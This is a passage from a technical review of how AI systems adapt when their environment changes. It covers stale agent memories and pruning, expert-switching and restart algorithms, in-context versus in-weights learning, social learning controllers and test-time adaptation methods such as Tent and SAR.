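Telling agents to read back what the service had stored, and to correct any mistake, raised their success rate to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. But the agents needed 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three when their experience was valid. That is a lot of extra calls if the tools rarely change, but they are probably worthwhile before an action that is hard to undo.

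The services were small and artificial, and the agents had no built-in planning or checking. Most of the six models were lighter than their developers' strongest. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back its work after every write without being told to and nearly always recovered. So the failure is avoidable, but it affected the other models often enough that developers shouldn't assume a newer model won't have it.

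Outdated facts cause a similar problem. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models 74 questions along with a memory that contained the current answer. In one condition the memory also contained an unrelated fact, and in the other an older answer to the same question. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated fact but only 33 with the older answer, even though the prompt specified which statement was newer. Qwen3's score fell only from 74 to 65.

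At least one of the "current" answers was false (it credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd), so the older answer also matched what the models had probably learned in training. This may exaggerate the effect. Still, the result shows a weakness in retrieving memories by similarity. An outdated answer is on the same subject as the question, so a search for relevant memories will tend to find it.

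### Pruning, archiving and keeping everything

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition under which a memory that keeps everything is worse than no memory:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that retrieval returns an outdated record, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the gain in success from records that are still correct. If retrieval returns an outdated record 80% of the time and the agent follows it 60% of the time, outdated records cause failure in 48% of tasks. The memory then does net harm unless correct records raise success by more than 48 percentage points.

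Their remedy is to take a record out of use once enough evidence contradicts it. Each record has a key, such as "preferred airline", and a value. TEPA counts the later observations that support the value (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that it is still valid as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a record with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions before q fell that low. TEPA therefore also revokes a record if its recent success rate, based on at least three results, falls below 0.34. If only the last three results count, two failures are enough to revoke the record.

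In a simulated stream of tasks, the correct way to use a tool was eventually reversed. During the reversal, an agent that kept every record in memory succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% with no memory and 95% with TEPA. Replacing old records with newer successful ones also resulted in 21% success, because the old record kept causing failures and the agent rarely had a new success to replace it with. A skill library updated only from successes could get stuck in the same way.

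A fixed program made the decisions instead of a language model, and the keys were always clear, so these figures show how the rules work more than how well a real agent would do. TEPA was also less impressive when users' preferences changed. A version that tested new records before using them did far better than a memory that kept everything, but over the whole stream it did no better than having no memory.

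Other systems prune by different rules, each of which would work badly under some kinds of change. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent that deletes a skill after five rounds without use. That is reasonable when each library serves a single task, as it does there. A longer-lived agent following this rule would delete a skill for preparing annual accounts long before the next accounts were due. It would also leave many outdated skills in its library, since the agents in the *Experience Rot* tests kept using theirs.

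Pruning by failure rate targets outdated skills better, but it depends on detecting failures. If a service silently accepts a wrong call and the agent reports success, the skill's record may even improve. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) removes skills that fail too often, but only after a minimum number of uses, and it tolerates more failures from skills that have been in the library longer. These rules protect good skills from a run of bad luck, but they also keep the oldest skills in use for longer after a sudden change.

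Permanently deleting a skill is a problem when the conditions it suited return. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets an agent regenerate a retired skill if the agent starts failing without it, but permanently excludes skills judged harmful and new ones that resemble them. If a tool's interface changed and later changed back, a skill that was harmful only in between could stay excluded after it became correct again.

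Pruning is most clearly justified for what the model sees while it works. SpeedRunner's smaller library cost less, and TEPA's results show how much damage an outdated record can do if retrieval keeps returning it. Designers can still keep old skills in an archive, where they take up disk space but none of the model's input. TEPA keeps its revoked records, and SpeedRunner saves earlier versions of its library, which its coding agent can consult. An agent could then restore an old skill instead of relearning it from new failures. It should test the skill before relying on it, since the tools may have changed again while the skill was out of use.

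## The case for switching how the system learns

The parcel machine can switch from the sticker rule to the padding rule after a change of supplier only because it already has both. If the new supplier also pads every box alike, both rules fail and the machine needs a new one. It could learn one by trial and error, testing other measurements such as the box's weight, or by watching an experienced worker sort parcels and imitating the results. Moving from one of these ways of learning to the other would be learning-strategy switching.

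A system can use its recent results alone to decide when to switch between strategies it already has. To decide when to change how it learns, it must also consider how long the new conditions will last, how reliable the available information is and how much it would lose by exploring. Mathematical theory covers switching between strategies well, but the evidence on switching between ways of learning comes mostly from small, artificial tasks.

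### Keeping unused strategies within reach

Holland's classifier systems used bids to move control from one rule to another. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gave a method with a mathematical guarantee. An expert here is anything that makes predictions, such as the sticker rule or the padding rule.

Exponential weighting is the simplest way to combine experts. Each expert has a weight, and after every round the system multiplies that weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's loss (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer) and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, each mistake cuts an expert's weight by 39%.

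This works well until the environment changes. After 1,000 of the old supplier's parcels, the sticker rule has made about 50 mistakes and the padding rule about 200, so the sticker rule leads by 150. With the new supplier, the sticker rule makes 0.9 mistakes per parcel and the padding rule 0.2. The lead therefore shrinks by 0.7 per parcel, and the machine needs about 150/0.7 = 214 parcels before it ranks the padding rule higher. This delay grows with the length of the stable period, so after 10,000 old parcels the machine would have needed more than 2,000 new ones.

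The fixed-share update adds a second step, in which every expert gives a small share α of its weight to the others:

vᵢ = wᵢ · e^(−ηℓᵢ)

new wᵢ = (1 − α) · vᵢ + α · (average v of the other experts)

If α is 1%, the padding rule keeps at least 1% of the total weight however badly it has done, so the sticker rule's lead can't exceed 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6. After the change, each parcel reduces the logarithm of the lead by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on average, so even from the worst starting point the padding rule overtakes the sticker rule after roughly 13 parcels. Before the change, the padding rule typically holds a little over a tenth of the weight, and from there the switch takes about six parcels.

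Adapting this quickly makes the machine perform worse while nothing changes, because the worse rule always keeps some influence. The table is for a machine that picks a rule at random for each parcel, with each rule's probability equal to its weight.

| Share α | Extra mistakes per 1,000 parcels in stable times | Parcels needed to switch, from the worst starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary weighting) | almost none | 214 |
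| 0.1% | about 3 | 20 |
| 1% | about 23 | 13 |

If the supplier changes after 1,000 parcels, ordinary weighting makes about 150 extra mistakes before it switches, while fixed share with α = 1% makes fewer than ten. The 1% share therefore reduces expected mistakes if the chance of such a change is above roughly one in six. A share of 0.1% works better here because it causes far fewer extra mistakes in stable times and switches only a few parcels later than the 1% share.

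Herbster and Warmuth compared their method with the best possible sequence of experts that switches k times. When the loss in any round is at most one, the extra loss grows no faster than

k log n + k log(L/k)

where n is the number of experts and L is the total loss of that best sequence. The first term is the cost of finding the right expert after each switch, and the second is the cost of not knowing when the switches will come. The length of the run doesn't appear. The number of experts matters little, because going from two experts to 13,000 raises the natural logarithm of n only from 0.7 to 9.5.

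Keeping the extra mistakes few depends on getting feedback about every expert in every round. Opening one parcel shows whether each rule would have been right, but a damaged robot that tries one gait doesn't find out how the others would have worked.

The best share also depends on how often the environment changes, which designers rarely know. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* describes a way to tune the share automatically. The extra loss is no greater than that of estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, but the method needs more memory as the number of rounds grows.

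### Restarting a learner

If no existing strategy is good enough, a system can make its learner explore again. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) describes a method called MASTER that does this by adding restarts to an ordinary learning algorithm, the base learner, which receives rewards only for the actions it takes.

The base learner must keep an optimistic forecast of its reward. In an environment that isn't changing, this forecast is at least as high as the best policy's average reward, and the gap between the forecasts and the rewards received shrinks with experience. Many standard algorithms work this way.

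A change can break this pattern in two ways. Rewards can fall well below the forecast, which is easy to see. Alternatively, an option that used to be poor can become the best one. A delivery robot that always takes the stairs because the lift was slow won't find out that engineers have replaced the lift. A learner that has settled down rarely tries its rejected options, so MASTER regularly brings in fresh copies of the learner that have not rejected anything yet:

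1. MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. One copy of the base learner covers the whole block.
2. It also schedules shorter copies at random. If the learner's average shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, then in a block of 1,024 rounds each 256-round interval has a one in two chance of getting a fresh copy, and each 16-round interval has a one in eight chance.
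3. In every round, only the shortest copy scheduled for that round acts and learns. The longer copies pause.
4. When a copy finishes, MASTER checks whether it earned much more than the lowest forecast made so far in the block. After every round, it also checks whether the block's rewards have fallen far below the forecasts.
5. If either check fails, MASTER discards everything and starts again with a block of one round.

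Short copies can detect a large improvement quickly. A small improvement takes more rounds to distinguish from noise, so the longer copies are used to detect it.

Wei and Luo measure success by dynamic regret, which is the difference between the total reward of the best policy for each round and the reward the system received. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove that in most of the settings they study it is at most the smaller of

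√(LT) and Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T

where T is the number of rounds, L is the number of stretches without a change, and Δ is the total size of all the changes. Suppose T is a million and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ten stable stretches, the first expression is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the maximum reward. Earlier methods that restart on a fixed schedule or learn from a fixed window of recent data have a limit of about 21,500 in the same case. If the environment instead drifts slightly in every round and the changes add up to 1, the first expression is a million, which guarantees nothing, but the second is 11,000. MASTER achieves whichever is smaller without knowing L or Δ in advance.

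These figures show how the losses grow but don't predict what a real system would lose. The base learner also needs a guarantee that the large neural networks in most current robots and agents don't have. For a task that never resets, the method must be given L, Δ, or a measure of how hard it can be to get from one state to another. If none of these is available, Wei and Luo use an additional technique that raises the limit by a term of T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million rounds.

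Under a limit on total regret, one disaster also counts as no worse than many small losses with the same sum. A robot at the edge of a cliff, for example, shouldn't switch to a new learner that tries every action again. Discarding all earlier knowledge is also wasteful if the old conditions return, though a designer could combine restarts with saved strategies.

### When learning is not worth its cost

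Restarting helps only if the system has enough time to learn and then to use what it has learned. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when that is true in a simple case. An agent lives for T rounds and chooses between two options in each. The safe option always gives a reward of 0. The risky one gives a noisy reward whose average, μ, is fixed within a lifetime but differs between lifetimes. μ is drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, so the risky option is usually worse but sometimes much better.

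The best plan is to try the risky option n times and then stay with whichever option looks better. The expected total reward is

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(the estimate of μ is above 0)]

The first term is the expected loss from the trials, which is 1 per trial. The second is the gain from choosing the risky option in the remaining rounds when it looks good.

In the easiest case, the payments have no noise and a single trial reveals μ. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the risky option is better in 16% of lifetimes, and knowing μ is worth 0.083 per remaining round on average. The trial is then worthwhile only in a lifetime of at least 14 rounds. If the standard deviation is 0.5, knowing μ is worth only 0.004 per remaining round, and the lifetime has to be at least 237 rounds. Noise makes learning even less attractive, because one trial no longer reveals μ.

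Fixed behaviour is best in two situations. In one, the best choice is nearly always the same, so there is little to learn. In the other, adapting would be valuable, but the agent couldn't finish learning in time to benefit.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks with memory on the same task, under many combinations of spread and noise. The networks came close to the calculated optimum. Some learned to explore and adapt, while others learned to take the safe option every time. Near the boundary between these two strategies, which one a network learned depended on chance. Of 1,000 networks trained there from different starting points, some explored and the others never tried the risky option, even though learning was slightly better in theory.

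Results were similar in a small maze with a low reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of five places and a high reward in one of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the low reward. With longer lifetimes, they searched for the medium reward and eventually for the high one. The agents earned less reward per step when tested with more or less time than they had in training.

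This is a problem for designers who want a robot to adapt quickly to avoid damaging itself. Lange and Sprekeler point out that training the robot to adapt over a short period favours behaviour that explores too little or doesn't adapt at all. They also suspect that the length of a lifetime in their task corresponds to how long a changing environment stays the same. That is plausible, since both limit how long new knowledge remains useful, but their environments never changed within a lifetime.

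### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, can also learn either fixed or adaptive behaviour. In-weights learning suits facts that stay the same throughout training, while in-context learning suits new facts supplied in each prompt. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested how the training environment determines which kind of learning a transformer uses in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*.

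In the first of two tasks, the prompt contained ten points on a wave, and the model had to predict another point on it. In the second, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two characters with their labels, and the model then had to label one of those two characters. It could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

The experimenters varied two properties of each task. Stability was how much the wave or the hidden labels stayed the same between training steps, and cue reliability was how accurate the examples in the prompt were. To find out which source a model used, they gave it prompts that contradicted the current training environment and checked whether its answer matched the prompt or the environment.

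After 50,000 training steps, models from stable environments relied mostly on their weights, while models from volatile environments with reliable cues relied mostly on the prompt. Much of this difference arises because stored labels go out of date. If each label has a 5% chance of flipping at every step, a label stored 20 steps ago is right only 56% of the time, so even a fairly unreliable prompt is more accurate. In the character task, cue reliability mattered more than stability over most of the range.

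One result didn't fit the theory that Ku and colleagues borrowed from evolutionary biology. When the cues were perfectly reliable, models in the character task kept relying on the prompt even if the labels never changed. The prompt and memorised labels both gave the right answer, but copying one label from the prompt is much easier to learn than memorising all 1,623.

Ease of learning also affected whether models used the prompt or their weights first. In a stable character task, they first copied from the prompt and later came to rely more on their weights. In the wave task, with medium stability, they started with their weights and learned to use the prompt later. To test the explanation, the experimenters cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorising easier. In an almost stable environment with cues that were right 95% of the time, the models now started with their weights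 and later switched to the prompt.

This switching happens during training in response to the data, without a controller deciding on it. Once training stops, a model that has learned to ignore its prompt can't easily start using it again when conditions change. Developers who expect change should therefore vary the facts during training and put reliable evidence about them in the prompt. The models in these tests were tiny, with four layers. Nobody has shown that the same two properties predict the behaviour of a large language model, whose training data contain both stable and changing facts.

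### Learning alone or from others

A system can also learn by copying others. Bullinaria (2018) observes in *Evolution of Learning Strategies in Changing Environments* that learning individually should in principle work in any environment, but it takes time and effort and can be deadly. Copying avoids most of these drawbacks. However, someone has to discover the right behaviour first, and after the environment changes, what others do may be out of date.

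In *Meta-control of social learning strategies* (2021), Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues built controllers that switch between three ways of learning: individual trial and error, copying the most successful agent, and copying the majority. The simulated agents chose repeatedly between options with noisy rewards, and the experimenters occasionally changed which option was best.

Copying the most successful agent led to the fastest recovery after a change. But when the rewards were very noisy, agents often copied one that had just been lucky. Suppose five agents choose the good option and 95 choose the poor one. If each of the 95 has a 3% chance of earning more than all five agents who chose the good option, the chance that at least one of them does is about 94%. Copying the majority led to slower recovery after a change but a higher average reward in the noisy environments, because one lucky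 result has little influence on what most agents do.

The best controller followed a short list of rules:

1. Start with individual learning, and return to it whenever the average reward of the best-looking option changes by more than a set amount.
2. If most agents are choosing the option with the highest average reward, copy the majority.
3. If they aren't, but the rewards are clear enough to identify successful agents, copy the most successful one.
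4. Otherwise, keep learning individually.

Yaman and colleagues compared 13 methods in environments with two or five changes, with low or high noise, and with changes at random times. This controller earned the most with the least exploration. A genetic algorithm searching for a set of rules found the same ones the controller uses. Agents that only learned individually lost about three times as much to exploration as the next worst method.

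The controller failed when the environment changed gradually, because no single step was large enough to trigger its first rule. Every agent kept copying, so none tried the option that had become better. A neural network trained by simulated evolution to choose between the same three ways of learning handled gradual change well, even without an explicit change detector. The controller also handled it well in a mixed population, where agents using other methods kept exploring.

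However, the agents had unusually good information, because they could all see what the others had chosen and earned. An agent that could calculate each option's average reward could choose the option with the highest, as long as the group kept trying every option. The experiment is good evidence that no single way of learning was best throughout, but weaker evidence that agents need a controller when they can pool their results.

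A system can learn its own switching rule. Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network to guide 100 agents through a difficult search problem. Each agent saw the solutions and scores of three others at every step. During training, the network first produced random guesses, then copied the most common solution, and then copied the best one. Finally, it learned to copy the best solution only when that solution beat the agent's own, and to search at random otherwise. Searching at random seems bad for the individual agent, since a random guess is rarely an improvement, but a group that only copies never finds new solutions. The trained network averaged a score of 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 hand-written rules.

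Ha and Jeong gave the network a new problem in every round of training. When they used only a few fixed problems, the network learned to output one solution instead of learning how to search for one. This matches the results on waves and characters, where a stable training environment also produced a fixed answer.

### A proposed controller for observation and action

In a March 2026 position paper, Dupoux and colleagues propose a much more general controller. They divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. It works well with large amounts of data, but it can't select the data it needs and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns by action, adjusting its actions according to their results. It can discover new solutions, but it usually needs a large number of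 attempts.

Each system could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a model of the world in which to test actions before carrying them out, and a signal that marks surprising situations as worth exploring. System B can collect more useful data for System A by moving a camera or picking up an object. Developers currently combine the two in a fixed order. A language model first learns to predict text, which is observation, and then goes through reinforcement learning, which is action. Engineers choose when to switch from one stage to the other.

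System M, the meta-controller, would take over that decision while the system is in use. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, and connect or disconnect System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. It would not process images or movements itself. If a robot's predictions suddenly became poor, System M might stop it from relying on habit and make it explore or watch someone else. Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that crows and macaques similarly switch between copying and trial and error, depending on how new the task is and how often they succeed.

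Parts of this design exist separately:

| Job of System M | What researchers have built |
|---|---|
| Choose what to learn from | Active learning, which requests answers for the examples a model is least sure of, and memories that replay surprising events more often |
| Change what counts as success | Curiosity rewards for new or badly predicted situations, and training schedules that adjust their own difficulty |
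| Change the mode of operation | Controllers that choose between reacting at once and simulating ahead, and high-level policies that turn specialised ones on and off |

Agents such as MuZero and Dreamer also combine a learned model of the world with action, and they perform very well in games. But engineers fixed in advance how the parts of these agents interact. Nobody has built a controller that does all three jobs in one system, and Dupoux and colleagues describe their design as a blueprint. The blueprint doesn't yet specify which signals should trigger which connections.

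Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding those rules by simulated evolution. An outer process would vary the starting state of all three systems, let each resulting agent learn for a whole lifetime, and keep the variants that did best. Each lifetime would provide only one data point, so the process might need millions of lifetimes, each containing millions of learning steps. Training a good controller would also require simulated environments that are varied, realistic and changeable, yet run faster than real time. The researchers think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

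Another weakness of the proposal, which more computing power alone won't remove, is that System M's rules would stay fixed during an agent's lifetime. A change unlike anything in its simulated past could make it misread the signals, for example by treating a broken sensor as an interesting novelty and exploring it indefinitely. Yaman and colleagues' controller, which couldn't handle gradual changes, is a small example of this. Fixed rules for switching may still be less brittle than a fixed policy, because "explore when predictions fail" applies to more environments than any particular gait does. That makes the idea worth testing, but the proposal contains no experiments. Dupoux and colleagues suggest a suitable test, measuring how efficiently a controller switches between ways of learning as its environment changes.

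### What training on changing objectives may produce

Developers of language models already change the objective during training, by alternating between imitation of good answers and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Some AI safety researchers conjectured in 2026 that training of this kind can lead to three results:

- One general mechanism that works under every objective.
- Separate policies behind a router, which identifies the current conditions and selects the policy that suits them. This is called a conditional policy.
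- Repeated overwriting, in which each stage of training partly erases what the previous one produced.

The model is supposed to develop a general mechanism if the same skills help under every objective. If the skills conflict, it should develop a router when it can easily tell the conditions apart, but each stage should overwrite the last when it can't.

The speed of the alternation is a third factor. Suppose the parcel machine trains on the old and new suppliers in turn. If each box carries the supplier's logo, the machine can learn to follow the old supplier's stickers and reverse the new supplier's, which is right 95% of the time for the old supplier and 90% for the new one. Without the logo, no single rule about stickers works for both. If the suppliers alternate quickly, the machine learns the padding rule, just as it would if each supplier had sent half of the training parcels. If each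 supplier lasts for months, the machine has time to learn a rule that fits the current supplier's stickers, and then has to unlearn it after every change.

In a related workshop experiment, researchers trained transformers on regression (curve-fitting) problems. When the set of problems is fixed, networks memorise a small set but learn a general method from a large one. In this experiment, the set changed during training. Some models kept updating a memorised set, while others learned a general method that also worked on past and future problems. The more slowly the problems changed, the more likely a model was to keep overwriting what it had memorised.

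This supports the part of the conjecture about speed. It doesn't test the router or the effect of making conditions easier to tell apart, and the experimenters are unsure what determines which of the two results occurs. A model may in effect fit all the problems from some recent period, so faster change would give it more problems to fit and make memorising harder. One experimenter doubts this simple explanation, because a model might respond to a small change in one problem by updating only its memory of that problem.

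The three categories also overlap. A router and its policies together form one mechanism that works under every objective, and the conjecture's proponents accept that one kind of structure can contain another. To test the distinction, an experimenter would have to vary separately how much the tasks share, how easily the model can tell them apart and how fast they alternate, then examine what the network has learned. Measuring accuracy on the training tasks wouldn't be enough, because a general mechanism and a router can give the same answers on all of them. The two would differ in conditions that match none of the training stages, where a router has to select a policy learned for other conditions.

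## The case for updating the system after the change

Broad training, stored strategies and rules for switching all depend on what designers did before the change. The argument for updating a system afterwards is that no preparation covers every change, so a system that stays in use long enough has to keep learning. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) notes that training on one kind of shift, such as random noise in images, often doesn't make a model robust to another. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, argue that it is becoming harder to assume a fixed model can handle whatever arises in use.

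If somebody supplies correct answers from the new environment, ordinary training can resume. Adapting is harder when the system receives new inputs without answers. The parcel machine could detect that stickers and padding now conflict on 74% of parcels, up from 23%. That shows something has changed, but not which cue has become unreliable.

### Learning from a substitute task

One way round the missing answers is to train on a different task whose answers come free with the input. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used rotation. If a program turns a photograph by 90 degrees, it knows the angle, so it can check whether a network guesses the angle correctly. Their method works as follows:

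1. During training, the network has shared early layers that split into two branches. One branch names the object in the picture, and the other says whether the picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
2. When a new image arrives in use, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and rotates them.
3. It takes ten small training steps on the rotation task, which adjust the shared layers.
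4. The object branch, which has not changed, then names the object using the adjusted layers.

Training minimises the sum of the two losses, l_m for the main task and l_s for the substitute task. In use, the method minimises only

l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e) over θ_e

where x is the new image, θ_e stands for the shared layers and θ_s for the rotation branch.

Learning to predict how an image has been rotated doesn't necessarily make a network better at naming objects. A small training step of size η on rotation changes the object-naming loss by roughly −η times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients, so the step helps when both tasks would move the shared layers in similar directions. Sun and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simple class of models.

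The standard version of test-time training discards its changes to the network after each image. An online version keeps them and makes one update per image, so it accumulates what it learns about the new conditions. On small photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, the online version beat a rival method on 13, even though the rival had access to all the unlabelled test images in advance. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the rival had to find features that suited both the old and new images, while their network no longer had to work on the old ones.

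On video frames, a network trained on both tasks and then left fixed named 42.4% of objects correctly, compared with 45.4% for the online version. Online updating raised accuracy from 15.5% to 22.4% for dogs but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes, probably because it is less clear which way up an aeroplane should be.

### Learning from the model's own confidence

Test-time training requires a second task during the original training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed that requirement. Their method adapts an ordinary trained classifier by making its predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

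H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 99–1 prediction has 0.06, and complete certainty has 0.

Tent updates only the normalisation layers that many networks contain. These layers subtract a mean from each internal signal, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent recalculates the means and standard deviations from the new data and adjusts the scales and shifts to reduce the average entropy of the predictions in each batch. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters.

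The reasoning behind Tent is that confident predictions are more often right and corrupted images make a model less confident, so restoring its confidence may restore its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recalculating the means and deviations alone. In a later comparison, Tent processed 50,000 images in 110 seconds, while test-time training took an hour.

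A model can improve by learning from its own answers if most of them are right, but it will reinforce its mistakes if most are wrong. Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0% for a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits. When the network was trained on the handwritten digits and tested on the house numbers, its error started at 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

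### How a wrong model becomes more certain

The parcel machine shows this step by step. Let s be +1 for a red sticker and −1 for a green one, and let t be +1 for thick padding and −1 for thin. The machine's score is

z = a·s + b·t

with a = 2.94 and b = 1.39, and its estimated chance that the parcel is fragile is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose it adjusts a and b to reduce its entropy, much as Tent adjusts scales. The slope of the entropy is

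dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

Moving downhill therefore pushes every score away from zero, in the direction it already points. The push is strongest on parcels where the machine has fairly low confidence. For the new supplier, these are the 74% on which sticker and padding disagree. The machine's decision matches the sticker on all of them, and only the padding lowers its confidence. Giving more weight to the sticker and less to the padding can raise that confidence.

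| Stage | Sticker weight | Padding weight | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old supplier | 2.94 | 1.39 | 95% | 95% |
| New supplier, before updating | 2.94 | 1.39 | 87% | 10% |
| New supplier, after ten updates | 4.20 | 0.39 | 98% | 10% |

The figures are for updates that each use all the new parcels at once, with a step size of 1. Before updating, the lower confidence was a faint warning. Updating removes that warning and most of the weight on padding, the one cue that still works. Further updates make that weight negative, so the machine starts to treat thick padding as a sign of sturdy goods.

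*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes a similar benchmark, ColoredMNIST, in which the colour of a digit matches its class 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. The method it proposes supplements entropy with a check that destroys the structure of an image and measures how much the prediction changes. If the prediction barely changes, the model was probably relying on something other than shape, so the image is a poor one to learn from. This can work where shape is the reliable cue, but a designer has to know in advance that it is.

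### Collapse and its remedies

With many classes or an uneven shift, entropy minimisation can also cause collapse, in which the model gives nearly every input the same answer. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, traced this to a bias that exists before any updating. They trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital and moved it to others, where about half the images showed tumours. Updating lowered the share of images it called normal from 63% to 52% at one new hospital, but raised it from 85% to 100% at another. Similarly, a network with 1,000 classes called 25.5% of foggy photographs geysers before updating and 99.3% afterwards.

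On this account, the shift moves images of one class across the network's fixed boundary into the region for another class. Entropy minimisation then treats the merged group as one class and pulls it closer together, so each update starts from a more biased state than the last.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, analyse the last stage mathematically for vision-language models. If a model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, then the average probability of that class is at least

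e^(−average entropy)

A prediction's entropy can't be lower than −ln of its highest probability. If updating reduces the average entropy to 0.1, the favoured class must have an average probability of at least 90%, and if it reduces the entropy to 0.01, at least 99%. The objective therefore rewards collapse once the bias is strong enough.

The order and grouping of the data matter too. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested Tent under three conditions common in practice: images arriving one at a time, images sorted by class, and images with 15 kinds of corruption mixed together. The table gives accuracy on severely corrupted photographs.

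| Network and method | One image at a time | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with batch normalisation, no updating | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| The same with Tent | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet with group normalisation, no updating | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| The same with Tent | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| The same with SAR | 34.5% | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, no updating | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
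| The same with Tent | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| The same with SAR | 56.3% | 58.0% | 57.1% |

Batch normalisation calculates its means and standard deviations across the images in a batch, so a single image or an unusual mix of images gives poor estimates. Group normalisation and the transformer's layer normalisation calculate them within each image, which avoids that problem but doesn't always prevent collapse.

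SAR, the remedy Niu and colleagues proposed, ignores images with high entropy, because some of them produce large and misleading updates. It also searches for parameter values where a small change barely alters the entropy, so that a bad update does less damage. If the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, it restores the original parameters.

Newer remedies correct directly for imbalance in the model's predictions. Nielen and colleagues divide each image's entropy by the number of classes times the share of images that the model currently puts in the same class. At the hospital where the model collapsed, it initially called 85% of images normal, so each of those would have a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each image it called a tumour would have a weight of 3.33. Averaged over pairs of hospitals, a ResNet scored 87.4% without updating, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with this method.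 But the weighting relies on the classes being about equally common. When photographs arrived sorted by class, a vision transformer scored 53.0% with Tent and 42.2% with the new method at its default setting. Using a longer running average of the class shares raised the new method's score to 56.2%.

CAMA estimates the expected balance instead of assuming that it is equal. Its objective amounts to minimising

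average entropy + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π)

where p̄ is the average prediction for the batch, KL measures how far it is from a reference distribution π, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The method estimates π from the first few batches, using the order in which the model ranks the classes and ignoring its probabilities, which the corruption distorts more. Kang and Guo report the best accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 6.5% over the strongest rival.

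These remedies make updating much safer under corruption, where the task stays the same and the model still gets many answers right. They don't help the parcel machine. Its answers are split evenly between "fragile" and "sturdy" both before and after the change of supplier, so monitoring the balance of predictions would reveal nothing to correct. SAR's entropy filter, with its threshold adjusted for two classes, would discard every parcel on which the sticker and the padding disagree. The machine would learn only from the rest, and it gets 31% of those right. Opening a few parcels to check the machine's answers would help more than adding thousands of unopened ones.

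### Language models that change their own weights

A language model can write material for its own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage and write a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A program then trained the model on that text and tested it on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewarded the self-edits that led to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training with the learned self-edits.

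The reward came from questions with known answers, which makes it a stronger signal than confidence. But a deployed model can't keep updating itself this way indefinitely, because somebody has to supply the questions while it learns to write self-edits. The model's performance on earlier passages also declined as it absorbed new ones.

A different line of work builds the updating into the network. Such a network has slow weights, which stay fixed after training, and fast weights, which change while it reads. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide a text into chunks of 4,096 tokens. For each token, the slow weights produce a query q, a key k and a value v. To read from memory, the network applies the fast weights W to the query, giving f_W(q). To write, it adjusts W after each chunk to reduce

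−f_W(k) · v

so that the key will later retrieve something like the value. During training, the slow weights learn to produce keys, values and step sizes that make later reads useful.

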